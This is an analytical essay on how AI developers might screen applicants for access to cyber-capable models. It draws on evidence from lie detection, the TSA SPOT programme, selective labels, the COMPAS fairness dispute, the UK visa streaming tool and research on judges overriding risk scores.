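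Several of the research findings matter for how a programme might talk to applicants. People who watched a silent video detected lies no better than by guessing. Those who could hear the speaker did slightly better, and those who read a transcript did about as well as those who had both sound and picture. Lies were harder to detect when the liar had time to prepare, and an applicant for model access may have weeks to do so. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Petrie, whose livelihood may depend on the decision, could therefore make a worse impression than someone who applies on behalf of a large employer and doesn't much care.

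The comparison is unfair to access reviewers in one respect, because the people in these experiments judged brief statements by strangers and could not check anything. A reviewer can call Petrie's client or look up her name in a public register of software flaws. The few promising results on interviews involve questions that a liar hasn't prepared for. A reviewer could ask Petrie how she found one of her three credited vulnerabilities and what she tried first, which an impostor using her name would struggle to answer.

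That would expose a false identity or a false claim to expertise, but it would do much less against a skilled attacker who applies under his own name, with real credits and a real employer. Only his description of what he plans to do is false, and the reviewer has little to judge it by except how he tells it.

### Behaviour officers at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried something similar on a large scale. Its SPOT programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by 2012 and had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the programme combined human impressions with a fixed score.

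Two officers watched the queue for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception and related indicators that they had learned to recognise. TSA estimated that the officers took less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. Each sign carried points, and a passenger whose total passed a threshold was searched and engaged in casual conversation, which together took about 13 minutes on average. If the total then passed a second threshold, or a forged document was found, the officers called the police.

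SPOT combined its information mechanically, in the sense used earlier, but it was still inconsistent because officers had to decide what counted as a sign. Of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said some indicators were open to interpretation. Officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 officers were not connected with any referral in two years. Differences between airports explained more of the variation in referral rates than anything else the auditors examined, including officers' experience. TSA replied that airports have different passengers, which is reasonable, but it couldn't supply the data to test this explanation.

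At the 49 airports in the analysis, officers referred about 61,000 passengers over two years. They passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, so 99.4 per cent of referrals did not lead to an arrest. The arrests were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, forged documents and undeclared cash, and TSA rarely learned whether a referred passenger had a link to terrorism.

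A study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, was more favourable. It compared SPOT referrals with passengers whom officers picked at random, and found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. GAO found several flaws in the comparison. Officers knew which passengers had been picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers made up the random numbers themselves, for example by calling out "seven" and stopping the seventh person.

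The scoring also biased the comparison in SPOT's favour. Passengers whom the officers referred for suspicious behaviour already had enough points to pass the first threshold, while random passengers began at or near zero. Both groups had to reach the same total before the officers called the police, so the suspicious passengers were more likely to meet a police officer, which had to happen before any arrest. Part of the difference in arrests therefore came from the procedure and would have appeared even if the behavioural signs did not predict wrongdoing.

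The department rejected the auditors' advice to limit SPOT's funding and called some of their conclusions misleading. The auditors agreed that some indicators correlated with the outcomes in the data, but they considered the data too unreliable to show whether the indicators worked. TSA then shortened its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence, which covered eight indicators. Most of the rest were material such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations. In a further report, GAO noted that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint screening and explosives dogs but still had none for behaviour detection.

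Nobody knows how many terrorists there were for SPOT to catch, so we can't say how many it missed. The more useful lesson is that a fixed threshold can't fix a points table whose items don't predict anything, and can make those items seem more precise than a hunch. An access programme would repeat SPOT's mistake if its staff awarded points for "seems evasive".

### Why the outcomes are missing

A problem called selective labels makes it hard for access programmes to use the obvious remedy, which is to fit the score to what applicants really did. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain the problem with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Records therefore cover only the people whom judges trusted, who are not a random sample of defendants.

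The programme in the opening table refuses the 508 people in the left-hand column and never learns that 500 of them were harmless. It can observe only the 9,492 users in the right-hand column, who include two attackers, and a careful attacker may also escape its monitoring. Nobody can work out the screen's sensitivity from that column alone, because the eight attackers who were refused look just like the honest people who were refused.

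A formula fitted to the approved users could also leave out a real warning sign. Suppose reviewers admit applicants with a past suspension only when something in the file explains it, like Petrie's thank-you note, and the database records the suspension but not the note. The suspended applicants who get in will then be unusually trustworthy. An analyst would find that they behave as well as everyone else, drop the suspension from the score, and start admitting people who have no such explanation.

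Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, treat this as a problem of identification, meaning the data are compatible with more than one answer. More records from the same reviewers, working in the same way, would not solve it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail too, even when the database contains everything the reviewers saw. It suggests using cases on which experts consistently agree. This suits hopeless applications but, like a model of the reviewers' decisions, would also copy any mistake the reviewers share.

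Some courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers can therefore use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. A developer could likewise assign applications to reviewers at random and compare the users whom strict and lenient reviewers approve.

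The programme would learn slowly, though. If it let in 100 of the 508 flagged applicants as an experiment, it could expect only one or two attackers among them. That is too few to fit a score to, and may still be more than the developer would accept.

A programme that observes no misuse may still not have shown that its screen works. If there is no observed misuse among *n* approved users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that misuse was below one in 1,000, a developer would need 3,000 approved users with no incidents, and monitoring that missed nothing. In the opening example, the rate among unscreened applicants was already one in 1,000, so this result would not show that the screen had reduced misuse.

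### Bans, flags and staged applications

Since serious misuse is so rare, a developer might fit its score to something more common that it hopes is related. SPOT's arrests were such a substitute. They were much more common than terrorist plots, but they measured whether officers could find people with warrants and drugs. The auditors cited a 2008 review for the Department of Defense that had criticised studies for treating success at detecting smugglers as success at detecting terrorists.

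Account bans are a flawed outcome to predict, although every developer has a record of them. Companies also ban people for payment fraud, spam and sharing passwords, so a score fitted to all bans would mostly predict those violations. A patient attacker takes care not to be banned before he gets what he came for. Bans also depend on whom staff watch. If staff look harder at freelancers' accounts, they will find more violations there, and the score will rate freelancers as riskier. The auditors found the same fault in the SPOT study, where suspicious passengers had more chances to be arrested. Bans for confirmed hacking attempts would be a better outcome to predict, provided that staff had monitored all accounts equally.

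Policy flags, which automated monitoring raises about particular requests, are more common still and less informative. Petrie's job is analysing malware, so her work would raise flags that a novelist's would not. A score fitted to raw flags would penalise the busiest defenders and favour people who hardly use their accounts. Human review can remove many of the false alarms. A developer could then count only the flags that a reviewer had confirmed as unauthorised work, as a share of each customer's requests, but it would still have information only on approved users.

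Staged applications avoid the problem of selective labels. The developer hires testers to apply under false pretences, without telling the reviewers, so it knows that these applicants count as malicious even when the programme refuses them. If reviewers stopped 40 out of 50, the estimated sensitivity would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error from about 67 to 89 per cent. If one applicant in 1,000 were malicious, the developer would need about 50,000 applicants to collect 50 real attackers. The developer could estimate false refusals separately, by investigating a random sample of refused applicants much more thoroughly than usual.

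Testers can imitate only the attacks that somebody has thought of. They won't normally steal a real researcher's identity or spend two years building up a clean account, and they lose nothing if they fail. The National Research Council criticised mock-crime studies of polygraphs for the same reason, and judged that they tend to overestimate accuracy. A screen that stops 80 per cent of testers will therefore probably stop a smaller share of determined attackers. If it stops only 20 per cent of testers, the test is still useful, because staff can act on that result at once.

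## Does a score reduce errors or only move them between groups?

A programme that refuses 5 per cent of its legitimate applicants may refuse some groups far more often than others. If one legitimate applicant in six is a freelancer, the programme could be refusing 2 per cent of employees and 20 per cent of freelancers. A new points table might lower the overall 5 per cent, or it might leave that figure unchanged and shift the wrongful refusals to different people. Most of the research on this question comes from criminal justice, and much of that concerns COMPAS, the commercial program that online participants nearly matched in the experiments described earlier.

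### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters searched public records to find which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above 4 as "higher risk". The percentages below come from its tallies.

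| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have a low-risk rating.

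The program's developer, then called Northpointe and now equivant, rejected this conclusion. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* defends COMPAS by appealing to "predictive parity", the standard that a higher-risk rating should be right equally often for each group. COMPAS did well by that standard, with higher-risk ratings that were right 63 and 59 per cent of the time. A rating therefore meant about the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the program's customers, mainly judges, and that the results looked very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

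*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) shows how to convert that difference into time served. Suppose a higher-risk rating always adds the same amount to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, those in the group with the higher false-positive rate then serve longer on average, by that amount multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates. If the rating added ten months, Black defendants who would never have reoffended would serve about two months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

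She also re-analysed the Broward data and confirmed both sides' figures. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races, and its higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable at any cutoff of 4 or more. But its error rates differed between the races at every cutoff. The gap was large even at 7, the cutoff critics said ProPublica should have used.

A later re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction matters for the developer's defence, because the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend depends on how many reoffenders the data contain. It hardly affects ProPublica's main finding about false-positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

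(The developer also disputes the claim by Dressel and Farid that COMPAS uses 137 facts about each defendant. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company explains that most of the 137 assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.)

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and the developer were measuring different things, and simple arithmetic connects them. Let *p* be a group's base rate, which here is the share of its members who will reoffend. Let PPV be the positive predictive value and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the people who won't reoffend. The result is Chouldechova's identity for the false-positive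 rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, it flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.4. Half of the people it flags will reoffend, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.5. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 20 per cent in Group A and 10 per cent in Group B.

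| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Other people flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 120 of 800, or 15% | 60 of 900, or 6.7% |

An innocent member of Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of Group B, although nobody designed the tool to treat them differently. Group A has twice as many correct flags, so it must also have twice as many wrong ones if half of each group's flags are to be correct, and those wrong flags are spread over fewer innocent people. A court could lower Group A's false-positive rate by raising the group's threshold, but it would then miss more of the group's reoffenders, and a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

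This arithmetic accounts for about 16 of the 21 percentage points in the Broward County gap. Suppose COMPAS had been equally reliable for both races and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, at the average values in ProPublica's data. With base rates of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white, the identity shows that the false-positive rates would have been 42 and 26 per cent. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS rated black defendants higher risk more readily, and so also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

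Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities and need no cutoff. They state three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

- Within each group, a score of 30 per cent should mean that 30 per cent of the people with that score reoffend.
- People who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
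- People who won't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone perfectly. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *y* the average score of those who won't, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

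*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, and therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless the score is perfect, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

ProPublica's base rates count new arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing rather than a difference in conduct.

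### The same arithmetic when misuse is rare

The conflict persists even when hardly anyone in either group is dangerous, because the identity depends on the ratio between the base rates rather than the difference. Suppose one freelancer in 1,000 would misuse a model and two foreign contractors in 1,000 would. If the programme catches 80 per cent of the attackers in each group, and its flags must be equally reliable for both, with 1.6 per cent of them correct as in the earlier example, it will refuse 5 per cent of legitimate freelancers and 10 per cent of legitimate contractors.

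Alternatively, it could refuse 5 per cent of the legitimate people in each group. About 1.6 per cent of the flagged freelancers and 3.1 per cent of the flagged contractors would then be malicious. This looks like the better choice for an access programme, because a flagged applicant in either group is almost certainly honest, and it matters little to a reviewer that flags are slightly more reliable for contractors. Making flags equally reliable would double the refusals of honest contractors because their group has one extra attacker in 1,000.

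Rarity also makes this kind of fairness easier to check. Chouldechova sets aside the requirement that a tool flag the same proportion of every group, because it is hard to justify when groups reoffend at very different rates. But when attackers are rare, a group's overall refusal rate is a good guide to its false-refusal rate (see the previous section). A developer could compare refusal rates for freelancers and employees today, without knowing who later misused a model. A large gap would mean that honest people in one group were refused more often than those in the other, unless one group contained many attackers.

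### Reviewers face the same conflict

Both results hold for any method of deciding. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that critics can object to any assignment of risk as biased, whether it comes from an algorithm or from people. Reviewers also approve some applicants and refuse others, so if groups differ in how often they misuse access, reviewers can't make refusals that are equally reliable for every group and also have equal error rates across groups.

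Reviewers can be unfair too, but their unfairness is harder to find. ProPublica could test COMPAS because the county had kept the score the program gave each defendant. Someone who suspects that a points table is unfair to freelancers can rerun it on last year's files without the employer item and count how many decisions change, but they can't rerun reviewers' judgements that way.

Researchers can still count what human decision-makers did. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, report that black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay money for their release. The figure alone doesn't establish prejudice, because judges who cared only about risk would also produce a gap if the groups differed in risk. Nor would the absence of a gap rule prejudice out, since it could offset a real difference in risk. But judges'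 decisions also show disparities, so it would be unfair to compare COMPAS with judges assumed to have none.

### Can total error fall?

The identity limits how a tool's errors divide between groups, but a better tool can still make fewer errors overall. In the two-group example, if a tool caught 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group and three-quarters of its flags in each were correct, the false-positive rate would fall from 15 to 6.7 per cent in Group A and from 6.7 to 3.0 per cent in Group B. Group A's rate would still be 2.25 times Group B's, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. But innocent people in both groups would be better off, and the gap between the two rates would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 3.7.

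Research on bail in New York City suggests that such gains may be possible in practice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used cases from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm used only information that judges also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and prior record, and did not use race, ethnicity or gender. Because New York law required judges to consider only flight risk, the researchers trained the algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to return to court.

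To get round the problem of selective labels, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges who had received similar cases by chance. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the algorithm can choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 did better, it chose the extra people to jail more wisely than the strict judge did.

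In a simulation of a city-wide policy, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand that includes failing to turn up in court, but they found reductions in every category, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities, so on these estimates the city could have both fewer mistakes and a fairer distribution of them.

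The estimates also assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations. Judges may instead depart from them in ways that create new disparities. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment with written cases in which judges who saw a risk estimate became more likely to imprison poor defendants and less likely to imprison affluent ones.

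Evidence from tools in use is thinner, and it is mixed. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* cites a carefully designed forecasting tool that influenced parole decisions in Pennsylvania and reduced violent and non-violent crime. The paper also describes a biased tool at a New York prison that led to low-risk people being wrongly denied parole.

The New York result is encouraging for access programmes that can build a formula from plenty of recorded outcomes. It is much weaker evidence for a table like Petrie's, whose designers chose the points without any. Even a score fitted to outcomes may work better for some applicants than for others. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which tests COMPAS on Hispanic defendants in the Broward data, warns that tools developed mainly on white people may not work as well for minorities. Similarly, if a developer's early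 customers were mostly large American companies, a score fitted to their records could work less well for other applicants.

### When the score predicts the wrong thing

The comparisons so far assume that the recorded outcome is the one people care about. If it isn't, a score can pass every accuracy test on its own data and still be badly unfair.

American health systems use prediction algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. One widely used algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with signs of illness in patients' records and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had been spending less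 on black patients than on equally sick white patients because black patients had less access to care. The algorithm predicted this lower spending correctly and so gave them lower scores.

A small change in score could determine whether a patient got extra help. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the algorithm automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, while enrolment for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended on their doctor's opinion. At the 97th percentile, black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

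The analysts would not have found this problem by applying any of the fairness tests from the COMPAS dispute to cost. They needed a separate measure of health. Once they had one, the algorithm was fairly easy to fix. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, retraining it to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The same mistake would be much harder to find and correct in the judgements of several thousand doctors.

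An access programme could make this mistake about benefit as well as danger. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity. If a developer measured this by how much an organisation already spends on security, a rural hospital would score lower than a bank because it has less money to spend, even if its systems were full of unpatched flaws. The score might still predict future spending accurately. The policy flags discussed earlier are a similar stand-in for danger.

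### The British visa tool

The closest case to an access gate is a system that the UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, used to sort visa applications. Like those who decide on access to AI models, visa officers judge strangers from documents and worry that a minority will abuse what they get. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the "streaming tool" was in use by 2015. The tool rated each application green, amber or red before an official examined it.

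Officially, the rating determined only how much scrutiny an application should receive. An official who wanted to approve a red application had to spend more time on it and justify the approval to a senior officer. *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) reports that about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

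Nationality was one of the factors, and the Home Office did not reveal the weights. It kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone with one of them automatically got a red rating, which ruled out easier treatment regardless of the other factors. British equality law lets officials examine some nationalities more rigorously if a minister authorises it, so it mattered whether the rating affected only the scrutiny or also the decision.

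A nationality could join the list if its members had many "adverse events", such as overstaying a visa. A refused application also counted as an adverse event, so the design would tend to keep a country on the list once it was there. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 2 per cent of those admitted from either one later break the rules. If the first country is on the list and its applicants succeed at the rate for red applications, it will have 514 refusals and about ten breaches, or about 524 adverse events. If all the applicants from the second country have green ratings, it will have five refusals and about 20 breaches, or about 25 adverse events. The first country would have far more adverse events, although travellers from the second committed twice as many breaches. The actual effect may have been weaker, since we don't know how the Home Office weighted refusals.

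The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it was discriminatory and irrational, and that a red rating made officials look for reasons to refuse. Foxglove cited the gap in success rates and a 2017 report in which the borders inspector called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". The inspector's finding is the stronger evidence, because an accurate tool would also produce a gap in success rates by giving red ratings to weak applications. The Home Office could have tested whether the ratings themselves influenced decisions by showing officials the same applications with different colours.

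In August 2020 the Home Office suspended the tool for a redesign and promised to leave nationality out in the meantime. It denied that the tool was discriminatory, and the withdrawal ended the case before a court ruled on the point. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) calls this the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system, but Monckton's barristers represented the charity that brought it.

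This case complicates the previous section's advice to treat a low score as a reason to investigate and not as a verdict, because the Home Office had adopted that arrangement on paper. If approving a flagged applicant takes extra work and a senior colleague's agreement, while refusing one takes neither, a tired official has a reason to refuse. An access programme could reduce this pressure by requiring the same written justification for either decision on a flagged applicant.

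It would also have to check files from every part of the scale. The Home Office accepted a recommendation to audit all three ratings, which is sensible because staff who check only red applications will find problems only in those. A developer should not deduct points for an earlier refusal or count refusals as evidence against an applicant's country, since either would recreate the loop.

### Whom would a points table keep out?

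Petrie's table has no line for nationality, but it still favours some kinds of people. Here it is applied to four other invented applicants.

| Applicant | Points | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's in-house tester who plans to sell what she finds | Identity 20, employer 25, authorisation 20, account 10, key 10 | 85 | Admitted |
| Engineer securing a hospital in Kenya, with a new account and no hardware key | Identity 20, employer 25, authorisation 20 | 65 | Admitted |
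| Student who found one flaw in open-source software | Identity 20, credit 5, account 10, key 10 | 45 | Refused |
| Former government analyst, now self-employed, whose past work is secret | Identity 20, key 10 | 30 | Refused |

The only malicious applicant has the highest score. This case is invented and doesn't show how often that happens, but it illustrates that the items mostly measure whether institutions have already accepted somebody. A dishonest insider benefits from that as much as an honest one. The student and the analyst have done nothing suspicious, but they score lower because the student is young and the analyst can't talk about her career.

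If the programme also deducted 20 points for certain countries, including Kenya, the hospital engineer would drop to 45 points and fail. The insider at the bank would keep her 85 points if she lived in a country with no deduction. Scoring by country could reduce misuse if attackers were much more common among applicants from some places, but the developer would need evidence from its own applicants rather than a general impression of where hackers live. The American order of June 2026 was even cruder, because being foreign outweighed any other evidence about a person.

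Removing the country item wouldn't fully remove its effect. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, a rule that doesn't use group membership can still treat groups differently. Professional certificates are harder to afford in some countries. Only some governments keep company registers that a reviewer in California can search. Applicants whose country only recently got the service can't have an account more than a year old. Each of these items may help predict trustworthiness and also act as a proxy for where the applicant lives. Whether to keep one depends on how well it predicts trustworthiness among people from the same country.

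Sometimes the remedy is to account for group membership explicitly. In Broward County, applying one COMPAS scale to everyone made women look more likely to reoffend than they were. Of those rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. ProPublica notes that the developer offered a separate test for women but that the county didn't use it.

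Petrie's table may do the same to freelancers, who can earn at most 75 points. Petrie scored 45, which is 60 per cent of the points she could have earned. If the programme marked freelancers out of 75 and kept the pass mark at half, she would get in. Marking freelancers this way would be a mistake if an employer's backing does reduce misuse, and it would give attackers a reason to call themselves freelancers. It would be harder to exploit a rule that gave applicants the other 25 points if an accountable party, such as a client whose systems they had tested before, would vouch for them.

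### Would reputation work better?

Many reviewers would say they don't need points to recognise a good applicant, because the security field is small and people know each other. They would be right about some of the applicants above. A reviewer might know that the former analyst led a well-regarded team, a fact her file can't include. A reviewer who knows the server's owner might give weight to Petrie's thank-you note.

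But a reviewer knows the people in her own circles, who are likely to have worked at the same companies, spoken at the same conferences and written in the same language. Reputation therefore measures much the same thing as the affiliation and track-record items, with no limit on its weight. A reviewer may also count one advantage several times, by treating an applicant's job at a famous company, and the well-known referees and speaking invitations that come with it, as separate signs of good character. The student and the Kenyan engineer would probably do no better with her than with the table, and might do worse, because the table at least gives the engineer full credit for a hospital the reviewer has never heard of.

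So reviewers who rely on reputation would probably make fewer mistakes about established people with unusual files, but more about unknown people with ordinary ones. Whether they would refuse fewer honest applicants in total depends on how many of each kind apply, which outsiders can't tell from the programme guides.

A developer could at least measure how much affiliation affects its own reviewers' decisions. It could take old files, change only the employer from a well-known company to an obscure one, and send the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers approved 60 per cent of the files with the well-known employer and 45 per cent of those with the obscure one, the developer would need about 170 files in each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

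## What happens when reviewers may overrule the score?

Suppose Petrie's score of 45 on the points table means she is refused, but a reviewer has read the thank-you note from the server's owner and wants to let her in anyway. The best argument for allowing this comes from Paul Meehl. He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the formula's prediction.

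The broken leg is easy to check and almost settles the question, and it is too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula. Petrie's note is also rare, but it is weaker evidence. It shows that the owner forgave her, but not that she will stay within the agreed scope next time. It also comes from the applicant, and an attacker, unlike a doctor reporting a broken leg, has a good reason to invent such evidence. Facts that count against an applicant can be closer to Meehl's example. If a reviewer finds an applicant selling stolen passwords online, the reviewer should reject him even if he scored 85 points.

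Reviewers can also add errors by overruling the score because of a fact that only seems decisive. Suppose a scoring table decides 950 of 1,000 applications correctly. Of the 50 it gets wrong, 20 involve a decisive fact that the table leaves out, and the reviewer notices and corrects 15 of those. But if she also mistakenly believes she has found such a fact in 3 per cent of the other 980 files, she will reverse about 29 more decisions, nearly all of them correct, and the total number of errors will rise from 50 to about 63. To avoid increasing the total, she must make this mistake in no more than about 1.6 per cent of those files.

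### What judges do with a score

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving its judges risk scores for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The state wanted to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

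The researchers also compared offenders covered by the reform with those it didn't cover, before and after it began. Judges had given low scorers less time behind bars and high scorers more, leaving the total about the same. If the scores had helped judges assess risk, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years.

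Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long been lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame. After the reform, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

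A Virginia judge who spared a 19-year-old may have known that he was likely to reoffend. She had an aim that the score left out, so her decision shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction. Access reviewers can have such aims too. One who admits the low-scoring maintainer of an encryption library may accept the score's estimate of the risk and think the benefit justifies it. To learn from overrides, a programme therefore has to ask reviewers whether they disagree about the risk or about what to do given the risk.

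Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky received a prediction of each defendant's risk but no advice on how to use it. A new law left the score unchanged but recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that decisions to set no money bail became about 50 per cent more common for these defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently been ignoring in about a fifth of cases. In a later draft that accounts for this, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased such decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cutoff.

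Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Something similar may have happened in Virginia with its separate tool for sex offenders. That tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell after the state introduced it, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Access reviewers have a similar reason to be cautious, because admitting an attacker may make the news, while refusing an honest freelancer goes unnoticed. A clear recommendation to admit someone like Petrie might make them less afraid to do it.

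Kentucky's judges didn't all respond alike, however. In the 2024 draft, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. The increase was larger for white defendants even among people with identical scores. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more black defendants followed the recommendation less, for black and white defendants alike. Overall, black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If every judge had always followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because black defendants had higher scores on average.

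A developer could produce the same pattern even if each reviewer treated all their own applicants alike. If the team that handles African applications overrules refusals less often than the team that handles American ones, an engineer in Kenya who is refused on their score is less likely to get access than an equally qualified engineer in Ohio with the same score.

### Are the overrides right?

When attackers are rare, the number of correct overrides is little evidence of a reviewer's skill. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the screen refused 508 people, of whom 500 were honest. A reviewer who admitted some of them at random would be right about 98% of the time. But the programme could have admitted the same number by moving its pass mark, and this would probably have let in fewer attackers, because it would have admitted the least suspicious people first. A reviewer improves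 on the score only if she lets in fewer attackers than it would while admitting the same number of people.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this test to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used one version of a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how many of the lowest-scoring 80 per cent would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the record of the people she released. To estimate what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released, they used the comparison with lenient judges described earlier.

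On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better, and the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same split. Nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so differing aims are less likely to explain the judges' performance than in Virginia. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately.

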